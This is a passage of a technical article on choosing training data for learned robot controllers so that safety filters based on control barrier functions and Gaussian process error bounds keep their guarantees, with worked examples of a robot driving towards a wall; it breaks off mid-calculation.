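# Selecting training data to preserve safety guarantees in learned robot control

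## Stating the guarantee and finding where the data enters it

Learned robot control uses recorded data to decide how a robot moves. Engineers may use the data to fit a model of the robot's motion, to train a predictor that separates safe states from dangerous ones, or to train a policy, which is a rule that turns the robot's present state into a command. A safety guarantee is a proved or statistically bounded statement that the controlled system stays within stated limits under stated assumptions. Data selection means choosing which samples or trajectories (recorded runs of states and actions) a model or controller uses, by keeping, adding, removing or weighting them. Many safety guarantees contain a quantity that engineers compute from the data, so if the data change, the guarantee may cover less or nothing.

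Engineers select training data because some learning methods become too slow for a control loop as the dataset grows, some samples are mislabelled, and some demonstrations show unwanted behaviour. After selection, they need separate evidence that the model is accurate enough, that the training set is clean, and that the deployed controller is safe. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong near a critical obstacle, and a clean dataset can contain too few samples there.

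### The safe set and the safety filter

Take a small robot that drives along a straight track towards a wall. Its position is x, in metres, and the wall stands at x = 1. The controller commands a speed u, in metres per second, and a slope in the floor adds an unknown drift d, so the position changes at the rate dx/dt = u + d. This is a simple case of a form that covers many robots:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

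Here x is the state (in general a list of positions and speeds), f describes the motion without any command, and g describes how the command acts. For the robot on the track, f is the drift d and g is 1.

The safe set is the set of states that the robot may occupy. A function h marks it out by being zero or positive inside and negative outside; for the wall, h = 1 − x, the distance still left. Safety then means forward invariance: a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Checking this directly would require a forecast of every possible future. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, replace the forecast with an inequality that a controller can check at the present instant. Its simplest version is

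dh/dt ≥ −γh

with a positive constant γ, the gain. Far from the wall h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. At the wall the right-hand side is zero and h may not fall any further. Integrating the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which stays positive for a robot that starts with some distance left. Earlier work demanded dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, a rule under which the robot could never move closer to the wall at all.

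A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state in a region that contains the safe set, at least one allowed command satisfies the inequality. Ames and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant under any controller that satisfies the inequality and whose commands vary smoothly enough with the state. *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) treats the CBF as one kind of certificate function, a scalar function of the state that proves safety or stability if its rate of change is kept within a bound.

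A safety filter applies the inequality between an existing controller and the motor. At each instant, the filter finds the command u closest to the controller's proposed command u_ref that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh. If u_ref already satisfies the inequality, it passes unchanged. With known dynamics, the constraint is linear in u and this optimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

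Suppose the robot is at x = 0.5, so h = 0.5, and the gain is 1. Since dh/dt = −(u + d), the inequality becomes u ≤ 0.5 − d. If the drift d is known to be exactly 0.1, the filter allows speeds up to 0.4. It leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 unchanged and reduces a proposed speed of 0.9 to 0.4.

A filter can choose a command only if at least one allowed action satisfies its condition at the present state. This property is called feasibility, and motor limits can destroy it. The problem is harder when the motor sets acceleration instead of speed, because u then does not appear in dh/dt. Ames and colleagues give a construction for that case, warn that it may fail under input limits, and leave the design question open. For linear systems with affine safety functions, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly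 describes the states in which the filter has a solution and uses a linear program to certify whole regions.

### Learning the unknown term

In practice nobody hands the engineer the value of d. Choi and colleagues start from an approximate model of the robot and collect everything that it gets wrong about dh/dt into one unknown term, Δ(x, u). The safety condition becomes

(dh/dt according to the approximate model) + Δ(x, u) + γh ≥ 0

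For the robot on the track, an approximate model that ignores the slope is dx/dt = u, which makes Δ equal to −d. Engineers get noisy samples of Δ from recorded runs by numerically differentiating h along each run and subtracting the rate that the approximate model predicts.

To predict Δ where no measurement exists, they use a Gaussian process (GP), a regression method that returns a prediction and an uncertainty, both computed from the stored data. A kernel k(x, x′) expresses how strongly the unknown values at two points correlate, typically more strongly when the points lie close together. With N measurements stacked in a vector y and noise variance σₙ², the mean and variance at a new point x are

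μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(x)

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of stored points and k(x) holds those between the stored points and x. (For Δ, the command u forms part of the input as well.) The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The variance starts from the uncertainty before any measurement and subtracts a term for what the data reveal. The measured values y do not occur in it, only the places where the measurements came from. With the kernel and noise level fixed, removing a sample can therefore never reduce the uncertainty.

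An error bound is an interval around a learned prediction that contains the true value with a stated probability. For a GP it usually has the form μ ± βσ, with a factor β that depends on the assumptions and on the probability wanted. The filter then uses the pessimistic end of the interval:

(dh/dt according to the approximate model) + μ − βσ + γh ≥ 0

If the interval is valid, a command that satisfies this stricter condition also satisfies the true one with at least the stated probability. Because σ depends on u, the filter becomes a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program.

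Suppose the robot's estimated drift is 0.1 and the error bound is 0.2. The drift could then be as high as 0.3, so the filter allows u up to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. With an error bound of 0.7, the drift could be as high as 0.8, so u must be at most −0.3 and the robot must back away. If the motor's fastest reverse command is −0.2, the filter permits no command the motor can deliver. With a true drift of 0.1, the robot could safely stand still or advance at up to 0.4, but the filter rejects these commands because the data cannot rule out a drift of 0.8.

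A calculation relates the two error bounds to amounts of data. Suppose the drift is the same everywhere, the GP gives it a standard deviation of 0.25 before any measurement, and each measurement has noise with the same standard deviation. After N measurements, σ = 0.25/√(1 + N). With β = 4, the error bound is 1/√(1 + N), which is 0.2 for 24 measurements and about 0.7 for one. If the estimate stays at 0.1, two measurements are just enough to make the filter feasible at x = 0.5, and the other 22 allow a higher speed.

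The filter needs a tighter error bound closer to the wall. At x = 0.5 it stays feasible with any bound up to 0.6, but at the wall the bound must be 0.1 or less. A subset of the data can therefore pass a check at the robot's current state and fail the same check half a metre closer to the wall.

Choi and colleagues attribute infeasibility to both insufficient data and limited motors, and say that it often can't be eliminated entirely on real robots. When no command satisfies the condition, they use the one within the motor's limits that violates it least, which here is full reverse at −0.2. This keeps the robot running but doesn't restore the guarantee. So as long as the error bound is valid, the first effect of losing data is that fewer actions are permitted.

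### When the error bound is wrong

The guarantee depends mostly on that proviso. If the interval misses the true drift, the filter still approves commands, some of them falsely. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) points out that any error in the learned rate of change can lead to such falsely certified commands.

The validity of the interval rests on β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examine methods that tune a system by trial while avoiding unsafe settings, and they set out a factor that can be computed from the stored data:

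β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

R limits the spread of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the regression, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The matrix K covers only the stored points, so selecting data changes β as well as σ. For the robot on the track, with R = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 2.7 for one measurement and 3.5 for 24.

The difficulty is ‖f‖, the norm of the unknown function in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions associated with the kernel. It measures roughly how large and irregular the function is relative to the kernel. A constant drift of 0.1 has norm 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, so β = 4 covers both cases. A drift of 0.4 has norm 1.6, and 24 measurements would then require β = 5.1. To choose β, the engineer therefore needs an upper limit on ‖f‖, which the data were supposed to reveal.

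*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that typical engineering knowledge does not currently yield such a limit, and that experiments with an invalid limit produced significant safety violations. Practitioners have mostly used a constant factor instead. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this family, and of its variants relied on heuristics that invalidate the theoretical guarantee. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem largely unsolved and expresses doubt that data can verify the assumption. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) partly solves the problem by deliberately over-estimating the norm from data, and includes a safety proof.

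*Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) avoids the norm by assuming instead that the unknown function is a random draw from the GP and that its steepness has a limit. It covers the region with a grid of spacing τ, bounds the error at the grid points, and extends the bound to the gaps with a small correction. The factor in front of σ is then √(2 ln(M/δ)), where M is the number of grid points. For a one-metre track, a one-centimetre grid and δ = 0.05, M is at most 101 and the factor is 3.9. The weak point is now the kernel settings, which must describe the real function. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) examines in simulation how badly chosen settings affect the bound. It also proves that the bound shrinks to zero with enough data, under weak conditions on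 how the data are distributed.

The guarantee also depends on whether its probability covers each point separately or the whole region at once. Lederer and colleagues bound the error at all points of the region at once, whereas Choi and colleagues write their definition point by point and leave the choice of a suitable bound to the designer. A robot that runs its filter 100 times a second makes 1,000 decisions in ten seconds, so 95 per cent confidence in each decision does not give 95 per cent confidence in the whole run.

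Selecting data can invalidate a bound that held for the full dataset. These theorems assume noise that averages to zero, and discarding measurements by value can violate that assumption. Suppose an engineer has 200 measurements of a true drift of 0.1 and discards the 100 largest as suspected outliers. The remaining values average about −0.1, and the GP gives that estimate an error bound of roughly 0.1. The filter then uses a worst-case drift of zero and allows u up to 0.5, when the true limit is 0.4. If the controller always requests full speed and the error persists, the distance h follows dh/dt = −h − 0.1 and the robot reaches the wall after about 1.8 seconds. The error bound is wrong even though it is narrower than 24 unselected measurements would give. A rule that selects measurements only by where they were taken does not introduce this bias.

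Such a failure can still be bounded. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a somewhat larger set stays invariant under disturbances. In the example, h would settle at −0.1, ten centimetres past the line. A designer who draws the line at least that far in front of the real wall avoids the collision, but must know the size of the error in advance.

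### Safety predictors and copied behaviour

Training data can affect safety through the accuracy of a learned safety predictor as well as through the error bound of a dynamics model. Brunke and colleagues describe safety critics, learned functions that estimate whether a proposed action can lead to an unsafe state. Some are learned from yes-or-no labels alone. Other methods, such as the one in *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025), learn the barrier function itself from recorded data.

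Suppose the robot must learn where the wall is from labelled positions, and too few labels near x = 1 lead it to place the boundary at 1.1. The predictor is still right for 95 per cent of positions spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres. A filter built on it would keep the robot below 1.1 metres, so a controller that pushes forward would drive the robot into the wall. An error bound on the drift gives no protection here, since Choi and colleagues, for instance, assume that the certificate function is valid for the real robot.

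The third route is the behaviour that a policy copies. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded trajectories, commonly by minimising the squared difference between its command and the recorded one. This objective contains no safety condition. If three demonstrators command 0.1 at x = 0.5 and a fourth commands 0.9, the command that minimises squared error is their average, 0.3, which is below the true limit of 0.4. If selection keeps only the fourth demonstration and one of the others, the average rises to 0.5 and the safety condition fails.

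Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed dataset, without new trials on the robot, but it uses recorded rewards to look for a policy better than the one that produced the data. It has to extrapolate the value of actions that are not in the dataset, and may set it too high because no data contradict the estimate. Conservative Q-learning counters this by lowering the estimated value of such actions. Another method limits how far the new policy may depart from the recorded behaviour.

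Safe offline reinforcement learning assigns a cost c to each time step of a trajectory. The cost is positive when the robot breaks a constraint, and the trajectory's total cost is C. A cost budget is the largest total cost that one run may incur and still count as safe. If a simulator assigns a cost of 1 to each step in a forbidden zone, a budget of 10 allows ten such steps. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard test collection for this problem, with more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the cost budgets used with it, which are 10, 20 and 40 in two of the simulators and 20, 40 and 80 in the third.

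The usual training objective applies the threshold to the expected cost, which is weaker than setting a budget for each run. A policy with nine runs of cost 0 and one of cost 100 has an average cost of 10, so it meets a threshold of 10 even though one run has ten times that cost. Recorded costs can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues provide a tool that relabels some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, to test how algorithms handle misleading outliers. A selection rule that keeps every trajectory whose recorded cost is under budget would keep these too, unless someone audits the trajectories themselves.

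### How strong the guarantee is

Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims into three levels by how strictly constraints must hold. Hard safety means the system satisfies every constraint at every time step, under the stated assumptions. Probabilistic safety means it satisfies each constraint with at least a chosen probability. At the lowest level, training only encourages safety, for example by penalising violations. In the survey, this level also includes limits on expected total cost and filters that rely on a learned safety critic. A CBF filter can provide hard safety if the dynamics are known and a feasible command exists at every state. If the CBF condition includes a GP error bound, the filter provides probabilistic safety at best. Behaviour cloning alone doesn't meet the requirements of any of the three levels.

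Where the training method supplies no probabilistic claim, engineers can add one with a calibration sample, which is data held back from training and used only to set or check a statistical bound. If 300 independent trial runs of the finished controller produce no violation, the true violation rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because if the rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of seeing no violations would be less than 5 per cent. With 99 held-back prediction errors, a new error will be no larger than the 95th smallest with probability of at least 95 per cent. Both statements hold only for new cases that arise as the calibration cases did. The second is an average over those cases, so it gives no separate assurance for the states next to the wall. If engineers consult the calibration sample while deciding which training data to keep, they can no longer treat it as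 independent evidence, and the bound is no longer justified.

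## Choosing a criterion: relevance to safety or general information

Engineers who cannot use all their data need a rule for ranking samples. Many published rules come from active learning, which selects the data to acquire next, usually the data that would most reduce a model's overall uncertainty. A safety filter depends on only part of that uncertainty. For the robot on the track, the filter needs a tight error bound on the drift towards the wall at the positions where the robot will drive. If the rule ignores this, engineers may fill a limited dataset with samples that greatly reduce the model's overall uncertainty but leave the filter as restricted as before.

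### Predictive variance, information gain and coverage

The simplest criterion is to measure next at the state-command pair z where the GP's predictive variance σ²(z) is largest. This variance does not depend on the measured values, so engineers can apply the rule before they take the measurement.

Information gain expresses the same uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The differential entropy of a GP prediction is

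H(z) = ½ ln(2πe σ²(z))

and the information gain of a sample is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it:

½ ln(σ²_before / σ²_after)

In the earlier calculation for the robot on the track, the drift and the measurement noise had the same standard deviation, so the first measurement halved the variance and provided ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats of information. The first 24 measurements together provided 1.61 nats, and the 25th added only 0.02.

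For a set S of samples, the total gain about the unknown function is

I(S) = ½ ln det(I + K_S/σₙ²)

where K_S holds the kernel values between the samples in S. If two samples lie close together, the second adds little to the determinant, so the criterion favours samples that are spread out. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known. A greedy algorithm instead adds one sample at a time, always the one with the largest gain. If the noise is the same everywhere, this is simply the sample with the highest current variance.

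Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics*, start from a known result that greedy sensor placement collects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the information in the best possible set. They explain that robot exploration breaks the assumptions behind this result. Engineers can put a sensor at any site on a list, but a robot has to travel to each new state through dynamics that the GP is still learning. It may miss the intended state, and it collects more data on the way. Their method therefore optimises a whole sequence of commands to maximise the sum of entropies H along the path that the current GP predicts.

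They tested it on five simulated systems, from a pendulum to a running robot with an 18-dimensional state. They scored each method by its prediction error and coverage, the share of cells the system visited in a region of interest. On the pendulum, the version that replans at every step covered 46 per cent of the region and ended with a root mean square error of 1.4. A pseudorandom binary signal, a standard test input that switches between two command values, covered 22 per cent and ended with an error of 5.7.

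Coverage is easy to compute but is only a loose proxy for accuracy. On the running robot, a method that looks one step ahead covered 67 per cent of the region and the binary signal covered 51 per cent, yet their prediction errors were 5.4 and 5.1, a difference within the spread between trials. The prediction error is an average over random states and commands in the region, so it can be low even when the error beside a wall is large.

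When engineers select from recorded data, the candidates form a finite list, and a computer can evaluate every one and select any of them without the robot having to travel. The 63 per cent guarantee therefore applies again for fixed kernel settings. The guarantee covers the amount of information, but it does not limit the error at any particular state.

### Samples that narrow the set of possible models

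Information gain needs a probability model. Set-membership identification needs a limit on the disturbance instead: engineers assume that no disturbance exceeds a known size, and keep every model that could have produced the data within that limit. Li, Shi and Shi (2025), in *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems*, use this framework to decide which samples to store as data stream in. A coreset is a small subset that stands in for the full dataset. Their main case is a linear system

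xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

with unknown matrices A and B and a bounded disturbance w. Let θ be one row of the unknown parameters, z the state and command at one step, x the value that follows in that row, and w̄ the disturbance limit. The sample then rules out every θ except those with

x − w̄ ≤ zᵀθ ≤ x + w̄

Each sample limits the set of feasible parameters to those between two parallel planes. A controller that is safe for every model in the remaining set is also safe for the true model.

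The selection criterion is how deeply a new plane cuts. Its normalised offset α is −1 if the plane only touches the edge of the current set and 0 if it passes through the set's centroid. The algorithm keeps a sample if at least one plane has an offset no lower than a threshold α₀, which lies between −1 and 0. With n unknown parameters in the row, every sample kept for that row leaves at most this fraction of the previous volume:

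1 − (n(1 + α₀)/(n + 1))ⁿ

With α₀ = −0.5, the fraction is 75 per cent for a single unknown parameter. The guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. For a drone with 12 states and four commands, a row has 16 unknowns and the guaranteed reduction is less than 0.001 per cent. The actual reduction may be far larger.

This criterion selects samples using their measured values. As long as the disturbance limit is correct, every sample gives a valid constraint on the parameters, so any subset of the data gives a set that contains them. Discarding samples can only make the set larger and the controller more cautious. With a GP, discarding measurements by value can bias the estimate.

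The difficulty then lies in setting the disturbance limit. If engineers set it too high, some error may remain however much data they collect. Li and colleagues bound the radius of this remaining error by the sum of two terms, one proportional to the excess in the limit and the other to 1 + α₀. If engineers set the limit too low, a sample can exclude the true parameters from the set.

Li and colleagues prove in their February 2026 revision that the set's volume shrinks to zero with probability one if the data keep exciting the system in all directions and the disturbances regularly come close to their limit. Volume is an incomplete measure for safety, because an extremely thin set can still be long. Li and colleagues need further conditions to show that the set shrinks to the true parameters when the threshold is above −1.

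A smaller set also doesn't necessarily help the filter. Suppose the disturbance limit is 0.2 and earlier data show that the drift on the track is between 0 and 0.4. At x = 0.5 the filter must assume a drift of 0.4, so it allows a speed of 0.1. A new reading of 0.35 raises the lower limit of the drift to 0.15. Its offset is −0.25, so with a threshold of −0.5 the algorithm keeps it, although the highest possible drift and the permitted speed stay the same. A reading of 0.15 would instead have lowered the upper limit to 0.35 and raised the permitted speed to 0.15, but the algorithm would discard it because its offset is −0.75.

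### Scoring samples by the certificate condition

A safety criterion scores data by the margin the filter must keep non-negative. For a filter with a GP error bound, this margin is the predicted dh/dt (including the GP's mean) plus γh, minus the error bound. The filter is feasible at a state exactly when the largest margin among the allowed commands is zero or more. Engineers can compute this largest margin at each state they expect the robot to visit, then prefer the set of samples that makes the smallest of these values highest.

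Suppose the robot now drives on an open floor, with x measured towards the wall and y along it. An unknown drift acts in each direction, and the GP models the two as independent. The barrier is still h = 1 − x, so only the drift towards the wall appears in the condition. At x = 0.5, suppose the estimate of that drift is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.177, as after one measurement in the earlier calculation. With β = 4, the error bound is 0.71. Even the fastest reverse command, −0.2, has a negative margin of 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.71 + 0.5 = −0.11, so the filter allows no command.

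The engineer has room for one more sample. Sample A halves the variance of the drift towards the wall, an information gain of 0.35 nats. Sample B cuts the variance of the drift along the wall to a quarter, a gain of ½ ln 4 = 0.69 nats. B has the higher information gain, but it leaves the margin at −0.11. Under the safety criterion, the engineer would choose A, because it lowers the error bound to 0.5 and raises the margin to 0.1 if the estimate does not change. The robot may then back away at a speed between 0.1 and 0.2.

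This result assumes that the two drifts are independent. If both come from the same slope, they may have a correlation r under the GP. Sample B then also reduces the variance of the drift towards the wall, by a fraction ¾r². If |r| exceeds 0.82, that reduction is more than half, and B is also the better choice under the safety criterion. Engineers therefore have to compute a sample's effect on the margin, because the name of the measured quantity can be misleading.

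A score that records only whether the filter is feasible would be too coarse for greedy selection. In the earlier calculation, the filter's margin at x = 0.5 rose from −0.4 without data to −0.11 after one measurement and 0.02 after two, so it became feasible only with the second. A yes-or-no score would show no improvement after the first measurement, and a greedy algorithm using it might never reach the second.

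Engineers can also keep information gain and restrict it to chosen query points. Let Q be the states and commands that matter, such as those along a planned path. The information that a set of samples S provides about the function values at Q is

I(S; Q) = ½ ln(det Σ_Q / det Σ_Q|S)

where Σ_Q is the covariance of the predictions at Q without the samples and Σ_Q|S is the covariance with them. If Q contains only the drift towards the wall, A gains 0.35 nats and B gains nothing, so this version also picks A. But it takes no account of how much certainty each query point requires. On the track, the filter tolerates an error bound of 0.6 at half a metre from the wall and only 0.1 at the wall itself, while the formula gives both points the same weight.

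Choi and colleagues object that general-purpose information measures do not account for any control objective. They select each sample by how closely it aligns with the commands that matter for the certificate condition.

### The data that a given controller needs

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich worked out how the need for data varies from state to state when the aim is stability. The certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere. If V decreases whenever the robot is away from the desired state, the robot approaches that state, which may move along a reference path.

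Lederer, Capone and colleagues (2020), in *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control*, introduced a measure of missing data, the ρ-gap, for systems in which a single command drives a chain of derivatives. Lederer, Capone and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data on the Stability of Learning-Based Control*, extended it to a much wider class of systems. The derivation begins by splitting the rate of change of V into a part that the GP's mean predicts and a part that comes from the error bound:

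dV/dt ≤ V̇_nom + V̇_σ

With one state and one unknown function, V̇_σ is the steepness of V multiplied by the error bound. V falls, with the stated probability, wherever V̇_σ is smaller than the predicted rate of decrease. If V rises under the mean prediction, lower variance does not help, so the method assumes a controller that would stabilise the predicted system.

The allowed size of V̇_σ translates into an allowed variance, and the allowed variance into a distance. The M-fill distance φ is the radius of the smallest ball that contains M samples, centred on a state and the command that the controller gives there. Its unit is the kernel's length scale, the distance over which the unknown values stay clearly correlated. Suppose that stability at some state tolerates a fraction r of the variance s² that the GP had before any data. For one unknown function and noise variance σₙ², the samples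 are then close enough if

φ² ≤ −ln(1 − r) − ln(1 + σₙ²/(Ms²))

The first term depends on the task and the second on the noise. The ρ-gap is the amount by which φ² exceeds the right-hand side, or zero if it does not.

Suppose the noise variance is a quarter of s². If the task tolerates half the original variance, one sample within 0.69 length scales is enough. If it tolerates only a tenth, one sample is not enough at any distance, but ten samples within 0.28 length scales are. Close to the reference path, the controller's corrective action fades, so r approaches zero and the required density grows without limit. In practice, better data therefore reduce the tracking error that remains after the robot settles.

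The 2020 paper also shows that two samples from the same position can differ in usefulness. If the command multiplies an unknown function g(x), samples with commands near zero are best for learning f(x), and samples with large commands are best for learning g(x). If g is known, the bound on the final tracking error is the error bound on f divided by the controller's gain, so a higher gain can make up for missing data. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, the actual error stayed within the calculated bound after a short settling period, and the error and the bound peaked at almost the same times.

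To find the best 10 of 100 samples by exhaustive search, a computer would have to compare about 17 trillion subsets. Lederer and colleagues (2021) use a greedy algorithm instead. It starts with an empty set, computes the ρ-gap at the position of every remaining sample, adds the sample where the gap is largest, and repeats until the set is full. They motivate this approach with results from function learning but do not prove a counterpart to the 63 per cent guarantee. Because the algorithm checks the gap only at recorded positions, it can miss a shortage of data in places the robot has never visited.

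The selection was tested on a simulated two-dimensional system in 100 runs with random reference paths. Each path was split into ten time intervals, and ten of the 100 samples were chosen for each interval. The criterion used for comparison was mutual information, also called information gain.

| Data used for prediction | Mean squared tracking error after settling (×10⁻³) | Prediction time (µs) |
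|---|---|---|
| All 100 samples | 1.15 | 437 |
| 10 samples, mutual information over a uniform grid | 1.32 | 45 |
| 10 samples, mutual information about the reference path | 0.38 | 45 |
| 10 samples, ρ-gap | 0.16 | 45 |

Most of the improvement over the uniform grid comes from moving the query points to the path, which lowers the error from 1.32 to 0.38. The Lyapunov condition lowers it further, to 0.16. If the result carries over to other systems, engineers who have no certificate could get much of the benefit by choosing the query points well. The comparison covers one simulated system and reports tracking error, not how often the robot left a safe set.

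Ten samples did better than all 100, which is surprising because more data never increase a GP's variance when its settings are fixed. Lederer and colleagues point out that their error bound also includes a correction for the steepness of the learned functions, and that new samples in one region can increase this correction in another. A smaller dataset can therefore have a tighter bound in some places. This doesn't explain the result in the table, which reports the actual error, not the bound.

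The data is selected before the run, which requires knowing the reference path in advance and having enough memory to store one subset per interval. Choi and colleagues consider the selection too computationally demanding to repeat online, and note that it evaluates the data for one given policy. A safety filter may instead use any command that satisfies its condition, so a dataset too sparse to certify that policy may still be enough for the filter.

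Stability also does not guarantee safety, since a robot can cross a forbidden zone while converging to its target. The same derivation could start from the barrier h and its rate of change, but Lederer and colleagues neither derive nor test that version.

### Several tasks at once

Data that suit one controller may not suit another. Capone, Lederer and colleagues (2020), in *Data selection for multi-task learning under dynamic constraints*, search for the smallest set of measurement locations that serves several controllers. Each controller has its own constraints over a fixed number of time steps, such as a limit on position or on the distance from a reference path. The data should let all controllers satisfy all their constraints with a probability above 1 − δ.

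The measurements have not been taken yet, so the algorithm has to simulate them. It draws random functions from the GP, each a possible version of the unknown dynamics, and computes what measurements at the proposed locations would return. It then gives these values to the controllers and simulates every task. The score of a set of locations is the share of draws in which all constraints hold. The algorithm starts with one location and searches for the highest score. If that score is too low, it increases the number of locations by one and searches again. Capone and colleagues prove that the result approaches the best solution as the number of draws grows, assuming that the real dynamics are a draw from the GP and that the kernel is known.

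In a two-dimensional simulation with three tasks and 100 existing measurements, six to nine additional points were enough to meet the target. These points lay roughly inside the second task's circular reference path, where the regions that matter to the tasks overlap most. Some nearly duplicated existing data, because the numerical search had stopped at a local optimum. In 100 simulations of the true system run after adding the new data, only the second task violated its constraint, and the violations were small.

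The strength of this evidence is hard to judge. The paper gives the required probability of success as 1 − δ = 0.01, which is probably a slip for 0.99. The method scores candidates with 100 draws, and even if the draws were independent and all succeeded, they would only support a success rate of at least about 97 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The search also tunes the locations to the same draws it uses for scoring, so the score is likely to be too high. Choi and colleagues add that the method scales poorly to large problems.

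### Safe exploration as a separate aim

Safe exploration keeps a robot safe while it collects data, which is a different goal from selecting data that engineers can use to certify safety afterwards. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues mention two examples of safe exploration from 2018. Zimmer and colleagues choose informative paths made of straight segments under safety constraints, and Koller and colleagues plan with ellipsoids that they propagate through the learned dynamics to keep the robot safe. A robot on the open floor could explore this way without coming near the wall, and collect data mainly about the drift along it.

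Capone and colleagues compute where measurements would be most useful but don't specify how the robot should get there. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues limit the commands in their optimisation but not the states, so the path with the highest entropy may lead through a forbidden zone.

The two aims can also conflict. With sample A, the robot on the floor has an error bound of 0.5, and at x = 0.5 the filter makes it back away. If the drift varies with position, the engineer most needs measurements close to the wall, but the filter prevents the robot from taking them. Goal-oriented safe active learning addresses both aims by collecting the data the safety condition needs while that condition still holds.

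### The price of a safety criterion

For a GP with fixed settings, information gain depends only on the kernel, the noise and the sample locations. A safety criterion also depends on the task, the certificate and the current model, and a change in any of these can reverse the ranking. Suppose the open floor has a second wall at y = 1 and the robot is at y = 0.5, with the same estimate, uncertainty and motor limits towards this wall as towards the first. The filter now needs an error bound of at most 0.6 on both drifts. Sample B would lower the bound on the drift along the first wall from 0.71 to 0.35. If the engineer deleted B after choosing A, that bound stays at 0.71 and the filter has no allowed command.

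The ranking also changes as data accumulate, because each new measurement of the same drift lowers the error bound by less. A more serious problem is that the margin and the ρ-gap both use the GP's mean. If early measurements give a drift of 0.1 when it is really 0.4, the computed margins are too large, and the engineer may collect no more data where they are most needed. With fixed kernel settings, predictive variance is less affected by this error.

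Engineers can limit these risks by keeping the full recording and selecting only a working subset from it. Lederer and colleagues do this when they draw a new subset from the same 100 samples for each time interval. The online method of Li and colleagues permanently discards samples to keep storage bounded. Its criterion concerns the system's parameters and does not depend on the task, so the stored samples constrain the model just as tightly when the task changes. A general criterion like this is therefore the more cautious choice for a robot that must delete data before its later tasks are known, even if it keeps some samples that the current filter does not need.

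## Selecting data at each control step for a safety filter

Choi and colleagues built a safety filter that keeps the robot's full recording and can use a different part of it at each control step. Forty times a second, the filter selects a few dozen samples out of thousands, computes the GP prediction from those alone and solves for the command. It gives priority to samples that help it find an allowed command at the robot's current state.

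### Where the computing time goes

In the earlier examples the motor delivered exactly the commanded speed, and only the drift was unknown. On a real robot the effect of the command is often uncertain too, for instance because a heavier load reduces the acceleration that a given torque produces. The unknown term then has two parts:

Δ(x, u) = Δ_f(x) + Δ_g(x)u

Δ_f is the model's error when the command is zero, and Δ_g is its error in the effect of the command. The GP has a separate kernel for each part:

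k((x, u), (x′, u′)) = k_f(x, x′) + u·k_g(x, x′)·u′

If the robot has several motors, each command has its own kernel and the products add up. With this structure the GP's mean is linear in u and its variance is quadratic. The filter's condition becomes

βσ(x, u) ≤ a(x) + b(x)u

where a is the predicted dh/dt at zero command plus γh, and b is the estimated effect of the command on dh/dt. The left side is the error bound. It equals the length of a vector that depends linearly on u, which makes this a second-order cone constraint. The same filter can enforce stability if engineers replace h with the negative of a Lyapunov function.

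A solver finds the closest allowed command quickly, and its work does not grow with the number of samples. Computing σ is the slow part, because the variance formula contains the inverse of an N × N matrix. Engineers can compute the inverse before the run, in time proportional to N³, but each evaluation of σ during the run still takes about N² operations, or 163 million for 12,765 samples. Evaluating the mean takes only about N operations if the weights of the measured values are computed in advance.

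### Why one input direction can be enough

The filter needs only one allowed command, so the data do not have to reduce the uncertainty about every command. Choi and colleagues look at commands of the form u = αbᵀ, which point in the direction in which the GP's mean expects h to rise fastest. Their Lemma 1 says that the filter is feasible if some positive α satisfies

βσ(x, αbᵀ) < α‖b‖²

The right side is the predicted benefit of the command and the left side is the error bound. If the benefit grows faster than the error bound, a large enough command can make up for any shortfall in a(x).

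For a single motor and large commands, the condition reduces to βσ_g < |b|, where σ_g is the standard deviation of the command's effect. When this inequality holds, the error interval for the effect excludes zero, so the engineer knows which way the motor pushes the robot.

Suppose the robot on the track has a motor of uncertain strength, so that dx/dt = gu + d. The estimate of g is 1 with an error bound of 0.5, the estimate of the drift is 0.1 with an error bound of 0.7, and the two errors are independent. At x = 0.5, a reverse command of size v satisfies the filter if

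√(0.7² + (0.5v)²) ≤ 0.4 + v

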